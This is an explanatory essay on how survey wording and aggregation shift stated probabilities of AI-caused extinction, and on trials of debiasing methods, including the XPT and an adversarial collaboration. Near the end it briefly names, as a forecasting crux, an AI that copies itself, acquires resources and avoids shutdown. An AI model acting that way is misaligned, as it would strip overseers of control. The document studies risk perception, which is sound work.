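Pollsters also need to ask people directly how likely they think an outcome is. Brauner and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,100 Germans about 71 possible developments in AI. People's ratings of how good or bad a development would be were not significantly related to their ratings of how likely it was. If a poll finds that people dislike AI more after an accident, their estimate of the chance of a disaster may not have changed.

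## How the wording of a question changes stated AI risk

Asking people directly for a probability doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public in two ways how likely human extinction was, the median answers differed by a factor of 750,000.

### Percentages and odds

The institute ran this survey alongside the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and for the chance that AI would be the cause. Their median answers fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

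| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| From AI | 0.38% | 2% | 3% |

In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each disaster. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Dividing the old answers by the new ones gives

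$$\frac{0.05}{1/15{,}000{,}000} = 750{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.02}{1/30{,}000{,}000} = 600{,}000$$

With 8 billion people alive, a 2% risk means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means an expected loss of about 270. Price borrowed a limit of 1 in 10 million from commercial aviation. The first risk is 200,000 times that limit, while the second is within it.

Percentages are awkward for expressing very small chances. Someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls a podcast with Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she was optimistic about AI, then put the chance of it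 causing human extinction at about 15%.

Asking for odds also influences people's answers, because they mostly see odds used for lotteries and other long shots. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although they are the same.

### Two changes at once

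The institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so the results can't show how much each change mattered. Switching to odds might account for a factor of 100 in the 750,000-fold drop and the examples for the other 7,500, or one change might account for all of it. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

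Commenters under the announcement proposed the two missing versions of the question. One would keep percentages but give rare examples, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would ask for odds but give only fairly common examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five and a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. Researchers could randomly assign people to all four versions to measure the effects of the number format and the examples separately. The commenters disagreed about which effect would be larger.

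The examples affected some people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the rarest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. This looks like anchoring, but Karger suggests they may just have meant that the risk is very low. If so, they had no specific probability in mind, and neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million describes what they believe.

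Examples of known risks can also help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the right answer, which Karger gave as about 1 in 50,000. Lightning is a sensible comparison for stings because both are rare outdoor accidents. It gives people a feel for what 1 in 300,000 means, but it doesn't help them judge whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than that.

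The institute has tried to find out which way of asking works best. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to ignore very unlikely events, but overestimate them when asked about them. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters could give tiny probabilities that didn't contradict each other, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. It was also trying out questions in which respondents judge only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one.

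A year later, Karger described a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov on low and medium probabilities. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold. A method that works well for lightning and bee stings might still fail for extinction, which has no past frequency to learn from.

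### Whether experts are as easily moved

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second version of the question on superforecasters or experts. If the change in wording affects them as much as it affects the public, their estimates of 0.38% and 3% may reflect the percentage format more than their views about AI.

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected wording to have a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. Most of the experts had already formed careful views on these risks, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. The institute later found that both groups were much more accurate than the public on short-term questions, which makes a smaller effect more plausible.

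The critic who had raised the problem agreed but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose the new version lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. Superforecasters would then put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 in 263,000 and experts at about 1 in 333,000. This would reverse the tournament's most famous result, that experts were more worried about AI than superforecasters were.

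An expert may also have been sure for years that AI could plausibly destroy humanity without ever having had to decide whether the probability was 3% or 0.03%. The tournament's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which gave unsure experts an obvious starting point. But superforecasters had the same briefing and ended up far below 5%, so it can't have influenced them much.

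### The spread behind a median

The superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of only eight, but estimates within each group varied far more. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, with two much lower. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude.

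The method of combining answers can matter as much as the wording of the question when the answers are very far apart, for example if five people answer 20%, 1%, 0.1%, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion.

| Way of combining the five answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 4.2% |
| Median | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean (multiply them and take the fifth root) | About 1 in 35,000 |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person's answer. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the least worried person's answer, and would rise to about 1 in 1,400 if that person said 1 in 10,000 instead. The median wouldn't change, which protects it from careless answers, but it also doesn't reflect how far apart people are.

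A wide spread in forecasters' estimates makes it doubtful that they have a definite estimate as a group that the right question would reveal. But it doesn't show that wording affected anyone, since people can firmly hold very different views.

### Tasks and occupations

The best evidence that wording affects experts' answers comes from questions about when AI will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered one about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows when the combined forecasts for each question reached two probabilities.

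| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. For any year *t*, it follows that

$$P(\text{all occupations by } t) \geq P(\text{all tasks by } t)$$

The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. A head teacher also has to decide which tasks to do first, but deciding is itself a task, and the first question covers every task.

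The questions weren't quite equivalent, however. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a researcher who feared a world war could reasonably give a later date for occupations. People who answered the occupations question had also just made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Because they had just thought of a job that seemed hard to automate, the availability heuristic could have made full automation seem further off.

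In *AI Impacts Survey* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz considers another possibility, that researchers expected people to bar AI from at least one job. The instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, so anyone who reasoned this way was ignoring them. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. It was also more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

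The gap in years probably makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose someone gives full automation a 45% chance by 2060 and adds one percentage point per decade after that, so that the chance reaches 50% in 2110. If they lowered every probability by five points, it would reach 50% in 2160. In the actual survey, the answers to the two questions were only ten years apart at the 10% level.

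### Years and probabilities

Grace and colleagues also ran an experiment on response format. They gave half of the researchers fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability of success by the end of each. For machines that can do every task, the first group estimated a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34.

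Because the researchers were assigned to the formats at random, the format very likely caused the difference. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, found that their forecasts of human-level AI depended on how the question was framed. The wording of a question therefore affects people who work on AI too. The difference between a factor of two for experts and 750,000 for the public doesn't show that experts are less affected, because the first factor applies to dates and the second to very small probabilities.

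Wording also affected the researchers' answers about danger. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They gave a higher probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment when the question named people losing control of AI as the cause than when it asked about advances in AI generally, although the general question includes loss of control. Naming a specific cause may make the disaster easier to imagine, as with terrorism insurance for a single flight.

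These answers are now more than three years old. The AI Digest forecasters more recently gave a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes their milestone as AI being better than humans at every cognitive task. That leaves out physical tasks, so it would be easier to reach if robots lag behind chatbots. Those forecasters also weren't typical of AI researchers, so the 17 years between 2030 and 2047 don't measure how much researchers have changed their minds.

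### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompete any human software engineer. The average expert answered 23%. In November 2025, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the question hadn't asked for that probability.

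titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), shows why the two can differ. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share the expert should expect is

$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 35\%$$

The institute scored forecasts by squared error, which makes 35% the best answer, not 23%. If it had scored them by the plain size of the error, the best answer would have been 20%, because the expert thinks that share is most likely.

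The calculation also works backwards. With the same expectations about the panel, an expert who answers 23% must think rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. If the expert instead expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, the same answer means they think rapid progress has a 23% chance. An expert who thinks the panel will choose among the three options at random would answer 33% whatever they believed about AI.

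Few panellists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question, including its descriptions of the scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and didn't repeat at the end what people were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others did, so no formula can convert the answers back into probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Karger argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. titotal recommends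 asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

Another criticism was that no scenario described less progress than the "slow" one, in which household robots could make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panellists who expected much less than that still had to forecast votes for "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". Calling that much progress "slow" may also have suggested to them that it was the least they should expect.

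### The outcome and the deadline

Small differences in what counts as a disaster can also matter a great deal. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction and of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 1%, a sixfold difference. For catastrophe, their estimates were 20% and 9%, about a twofold difference.

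The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. A reader of Morris pointed out that 99.99994% of the population would have to die to meet this definition, and suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. A loss of 99.99% would leave 800,000 people alive. Asking about several levels of loss would show whether forecasters distinguish between them.

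The deadline in the question matters as well. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. When asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptical group 30%. Karger concludes that they disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous. Timing probably explains part of the change, but the broader set also included disasters that kill half of humanity and leave the survivors much worse off. Some sceptics may think those disasters are far more likely than extinction, so the project would have needed to change the deadline and the outcome separately to show how much each mattered.

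### Comparisons that remain usable

Comparing published estimates is risky when the questions behind them differ. For example, the often-quoted 5% from surveys of AI researchers looks close to the XPT experts' 3%, but the researchers' question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, while the XPT's covered only extinction by 2100.

Answers to the same question at different dates are much more useful. In 2022 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 37 years. In 2023 even the question format that produced later dates gave 34 years, and the two formats combined gave 24 years, or 2047. The second survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. AI researchers therefore probably began to expect such machines sooner, even if the 2047 date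 deserves little trust.

Groups are harder to compare, even when they answer the same question in the same format. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who remained were more worried than the superforecasters, but they may not represent experts in general.

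Comparing several risks within one survey avoids some of these problems. In the public survey, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all extinction risks when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, even though both medians were more than half a million times lower in odds. A ratio also cancels out a person's tendency to give high or low numbers. If one person gives AI 1% and nuclear war 0.5%, and another gives them 0.01% and 0.005%, both think AI is twice as dangerous. Such tendencies may be one reason why XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, though Karger suspects the reason is that participants differ in how fragile they think the world is.

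Even the ranking of risks can depend on the question format. The public in the XPT survey gave AI and nuclear war the same 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. In a 2023 YouGov poll with no deadline, 70% of people thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, and 44% thought the same of AI. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had people choose the single most likely cause of extinction that year, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Having to choose one cause exaggerates small differences, since if everyone put nuclear war at 3% and AI at 2%, nobody would choose AI.

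People can agree on some decisions without agreeing on a probability. When the institute asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, even though their median estimates of the danger differed by a factor of eight.

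## Trials of methods for reducing bias

Better wording can remove one source of error from a survey, but people also form opinions about AI risk in meetings and arguments, where nobody chooses the wording carefully. Debiasing is any method meant to reduce a bias, whether by training people or by changing how they make a decision. Psychologists have tested such methods for about fifty years, nearly always on topics other than AI.

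To improve judgments of AI risk, a method has to keep working after the training session. It also has to carry over to new problems, because there are no past AI catastrophes to practise on.

### Warnings

The easiest method is to tell people about a bias and ask them to avoid it, but this works poorly. In 1996 Wilson and colleagues warned people that a number they had seen could influence their estimates, and the number still influenced them. In the study by Levari and colleagues, people judging blue dots kept widening their idea of blue despite a warning. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) concludes from earlier research that teaching people about biases isn't enough to reduce them.

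Reminders may work better when they are timely and ask for something specific. Roy-Stang and Davies cite a study in which people judged information more accurately after being reminded to consider whether it was true. They also suggest that social media platforms could count how often a user has seen a message and offer to show it less, which would spare people the effort of resisting repetition.

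### Considering the opposite

Another method is to ask people why their first judgement might be wrong. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find the study they agree with more convincing and come away with stronger views. Asking the participants to be as objective as possible didn't prevent this. They were less biased when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result.

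The method also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. The price influenced experts much less if they first had to say what was wrong with it.

Listing more reasons doesn't always reduce bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along how something would turn out. People who listed ten ways an event could have gone differently became more biased, apparently because it was hard to think of ten. But that explanation relies on the ease-of-retrieval effect, which later researchers have struggled to replicate.

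Suppose someone estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as the product of three probabilities: an 80% chance that AI surpasses people, a 25% chance that such AI pursues harmful goals, and a 25% chance that people then fail to stop it. The result is 5%.

First, they suppose that this estimate is too high. They imagine reaching 2100 without a catastrophe and look for an explanation. One possibility is that a small accident in the 2030s frightened governments into acting. They hadn't thought of this, so they lower the last probability to 15%.

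Then they suppose that 5% is too low and that the catastrophe happened. Perhaps it happened because there were dozens of such systems from different companies, and only one had to go wrong. They raise the middle probability to 40%.

| Opposite considered | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.25 | 5% |
| Only that 5% is too high | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.15 | 3% |
| Only that 5% is too low | 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 | 8% |
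| Both | 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.15 | 4.8% |

Someone who considered only one direction would have moved to 3% or 8% and felt open-minded. Considering both directions doesn't guarantee accuracy, since each change could still rest on a bad reason.

### Training with games and videos

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known training trials, reported in *Debiasing Decisions*. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out certain biases. After each level, players get an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased their own decisions were, and practice problems. The videos explain the same biases and how to counter them, but include no practice or personal feedback.

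The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) and the tendency to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances. The second covered judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, assuming that others think as one does, and anchoring. The table shows how much people's bias scores fell from their pre-training levels.

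| | People who finished the session | Right after training | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 160 | 46% | 35% |
| Experiment 1, video | 83 | 19% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, game | 156 | 32% | 24% |
| Experiment 2, video | 82 | 26% | 19% |

Recognising a bias and avoiding it turned out to be different skills. In the first experiment, people who watched the video became better than the players at recognising biases (69 points out of 100, compared with 59), but their own bias fell much less than the players' did.

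The first game taught people to deal with three forms of confirmation bias, and two months later they also did better on three forms it hadn't covered, by 0.65 standard deviations. This improvement was still measured with questions on a psychologist's test. The experiments also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Retesting can't explain why the game generally reduced bias more than the video, but the two did equally well on anchoring.

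In a review, Korteling and colleagues found only 12 trials that measured effects at least two weeks after training. Only one of these also tested whether people behaved differently in a realistic setting where they didn't know that anyone was measuring bias. They concluded that there is too little evidence that debiasing substantially improves real decisions.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a test of this kind with 290 business students in Paris. The students played the missing-neighbour game either before or after a class exercise that they had no reason to connect with it. In the exercise, based on the decision to launch *Challenger*, they ran a car-racing team and decided whether to enter a race on a cold day. They could tell that the engine would almost certainly fail by comparing two graphs.

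Fewer trained students chose to race (58.8%) than untrained ones (72.2%), a fall of about 19%, although the paper's abstract gives 29%. The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had trained more than six weeks earlier. Trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing but not significantly more against it, so the game seems to have made them less eager to defend their first idea rather than better at finding objections.

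The students had picked their own training dates, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues checked for this by comparing only students who trained within three days before or after the exercise, and found a larger gap (72.7% against 48.0%).

A more recent trial, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), tested more than half of the analysts who prepare one European country's national risk assessment, along with master's students. The 40-minute training consisted of a short lecture and the same racing exercise. Both groups then showed less confirmation bias, on general questions and on questions about risks such as floods and terrorism. But after training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third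 of the questions. They took the second test the same day, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

### Longer courses and the Good Judgment Project

The effects look smaller when researchers combine many trials. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of training for students. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, so a typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. None of the trials had a clearly low risk of flawed methods. Swaryandini and colleagues say more research is needed to find out which kinds of training work best.

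Longer training may do more. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, compared students who took a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes, 397 in all. The class reduced four errors by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least 16 months. One was honouring sunk costs, an error that may have kept the Teton Dam under construction. The class did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Students who sign up for a critical thinking class may be more willing to change how they think, so the teaching may not account for all of the difference.

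The strongest evidence that training improves forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments run for US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Its researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to take a lesson of less than an hour on topics such as finding base rates and averaging different estimates. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones over four years of tournaments. The forecasts were about real political and economic events, so the lesson carried over to new problems.

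The improvement was small for any single forecast. If an event happens after someone gave it a 55% chance, their Brier score is about 0.20. A forecast of about 57% would have improved that score by 10%.

### Incentives and consultation

Paying people for correct answers sometimes makes them more careful. In one problem, people read about Linda, who was politically active as a student, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The more detailed option can't be more likely, as with the analysts' forecasts about Poland and diplomatic relations. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that 58% of people got this wrong when they weren't paid for the right answer, compared with 33% when they were paid a small sum for it.

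Consulting others also reduced the error, especially in groups of three. One person who sees the logic can usually explain it to the rest. If each person has a 1-in-3 chance of error, and a group is wrong only when all three members are, the group's error rate falls to 1 in 27, or about 4%. But one person can't prove to the others how likely AI is to kill everyone.

Discussion can still help when no one can prove which answer is right. The Good Judgment Project also randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate. Their questions usually resolved within months, so members could learn who was worth listening to.

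Larger payments don't necessarily reduce bias more. Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi very large sums for avoiding four kinds of error, including anchoring. The students took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better, if at all. Morewedge and colleagues warn that incentives can make a bias worse if people try harder with the wrong method. Paying people for correctly predicting extinction is also difficult, because nobody would be alive to receive the money.

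### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method partly because it lets people raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that looking back from an imagined future makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for an outcome. But the study looked at the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were right. It also suggested that the benefit came from treating the outcome as certain rather than from imagining it in the past.

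Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the full premortem method by asking students to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but the trial couldn't show whether the students' new confidence was more accurate.

A premortem about AI risk could also introduce availability bias. In an experiment John Carroll published in 1978, people who imagined a particular candidate winning the US presidential election came to think that candidate was more likely to win. An AI company's staff might similarly raise their estimate of a disaster just because they had spent an hour picturing one. They could balance this by also imagining that the system worked safely for ten years and explaining why.

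### Averaging independent forecasts

Averaging changes how an organisation uses forecasts rather than how anyone thinks. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity independently, that each estimate is off by a shared bias *b* on average, and that individual estimates scatter around that with standard deviation *σ*. The expected squared error of their average is

$$E = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

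Averaging more people's estimates reduces random error but not a bias that everyone shares. If everyone tends to be 10 points too low and the scatter is 20 points, one person is typically off by about 22 points and an average of 16 people by about 11. Adding more people never brings the typical error below 10.

In the XPT, taking the median made forecasts much more accurate overall, but it didn't correct the superforecasters' olympiad forecast, because most of them had erred in the same direction.

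The forecasts also need to be independent. If the 16 people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because they all read the same newsletters, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging three or four independent forecasts would. An organisation can preserve some independence by collecting written estimates before anyone speaks.

A person can also average two of their own estimates. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked people to date historical events, then to assume that their first answer was wrong, think about why, and give a second one. The average of the two was more accurate than the first answer, though averaging the first answer with a stranger's helped more.

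### Which of the three biases these trials covered

None of the trials above, or those that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, directly measured moving goalposts. The closest is the experiment with blue dots, where neither warnings nor payment worked. The question Lord and colleagues asked about the death penalty would be easy to adapt, for example by asking critics whether they would still call a test meaningless if the machine had failed it, but nobody seems to have tried this. Another option is to write down the criteria beforehand, which leaves a record that others can check.

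Setting a default is the best-tested method of dealing with status quo preference, though it exploits the preference instead of reducing it. Morewedge and colleagues describe a study in which university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu shot if they received an appointment they could cancel than if they received a link to make one. A government could similarly make safety testing the default for new AI models, but that would only help if testing was the right choice. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to expose status quo preference, but trials of whether it changes people's minds are hard to find.

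The Good Judgment Project's training is the most relevant to an expectation of no change, but it could help or hurt. It teaches people to look up base rates, which seems to have improved the XPT superforecasters' forecasts about green technology and worsened their forecasts about AI.

Of the three biases, only availability has had a fairly direct trial of a method for reducing it, and that was in medicine. Mamede and colleagues (2010) had 36 junior doctors review several cases and then diagnose new ones, including some that resembled a disease they had just seen but were caused by a different disease. The more experienced doctors did worse on these, apparently because the recent disease came to mind. Their accuracy improved when they went back and listed the findings for and against their first diagnosis. It's easier to show that such a method works in medicine than for AI risk, because a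 doctor can find out whether the diagnosis was right.

### Help from AI

AI can also help people make forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people an AI assistant for a set of forecasting questions. One version followed superforecasters' advice, and the researchers told another to be overconfident and ignore base rates. People who used either version were about a quarter more accurate than those who used a weaker model that gave no predictions.

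Surprisingly, even the badly advised assistant helped. People may have benefited from its knowledge, or just from discussing the question, rather than from its advice on avoiding bias. Without one unusual question, the well-advised assistant produced an improvement of 41%, compared with 29% for the badly advised one.

AI can also change firmly held beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that responded to their specific arguments. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that this works even when people think they are talking to a human, so the facts seem to matter more than who presents them.

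Using a chatbot to correct people's beliefs may not work as well for AI risk. There is plenty of evidence that the moon landings were real, but nobody has evidence that settles whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A chatbot could also argue just as fluently for a wrong estimate, and most people would be using one made by a company that sells AI.

### Arguing about AI risk for money

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the largest attempt to narrow the differences between people's estimates of AI risk. Participants spent months discussing their forecasts in teams and could earn bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded others. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

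Participants who commented on the results blamed the format. Some said they had to argue in written comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten what they were thinking. One said they never felt connected to their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### The adversarial collaboration

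In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a format that dealt with most of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together the 22 people who disagreed so strongly about the risk by 2100. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of 11 people who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

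For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated online and had moderated video calls in pairs, with one person from each group. In each call, they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

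| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But the discussions may not have caused even this reduction. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part in the debate.

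The participants proposed about 250 cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%.

This is partly because a person's possible future estimates have to average out to the present one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence has to raise it to 29.7%:

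$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

The event would greatly change this person's mind, but they think it probably won't happen, so the question will most likely shift their estimate by less than five points.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement wasn't due to a lack of effort or to misunderstanding, since both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

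The researchers concluded that the disagreement was mostly about the long term and about how the world works in general. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

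A critic could accuse the sceptics of status quo bias and the concerned group of relying too much on one memorable example. But each group could defend its starting point as a sensible base rate, the sceptics' for societies and the concerned group's for species. The groups' estimates are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong, but the project couldn't show which.

Opponents in other fields often don't persuade each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike the two groups arguing about 2100, many of those scholars could run an experiment together to test their theories.

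### Using knowledge of biases against opponents

People who learn about biases may mostly look for them in others. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found that analysts and students thought they were less biased than the average person, both before and after training. How biased they thought they were had no detectable relation to how biased they were. People who are sure they are objective may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging AI risk.

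Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration soon argued about the concerned group's motives. One suggested that people who work on AI safety may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake. The suggestion is reasonable, but a reader could as easily find a motive for the superforecasters, whose reputation depends on a method that relies heavily on the past, and neither motive would change the probability of a catastrophe.

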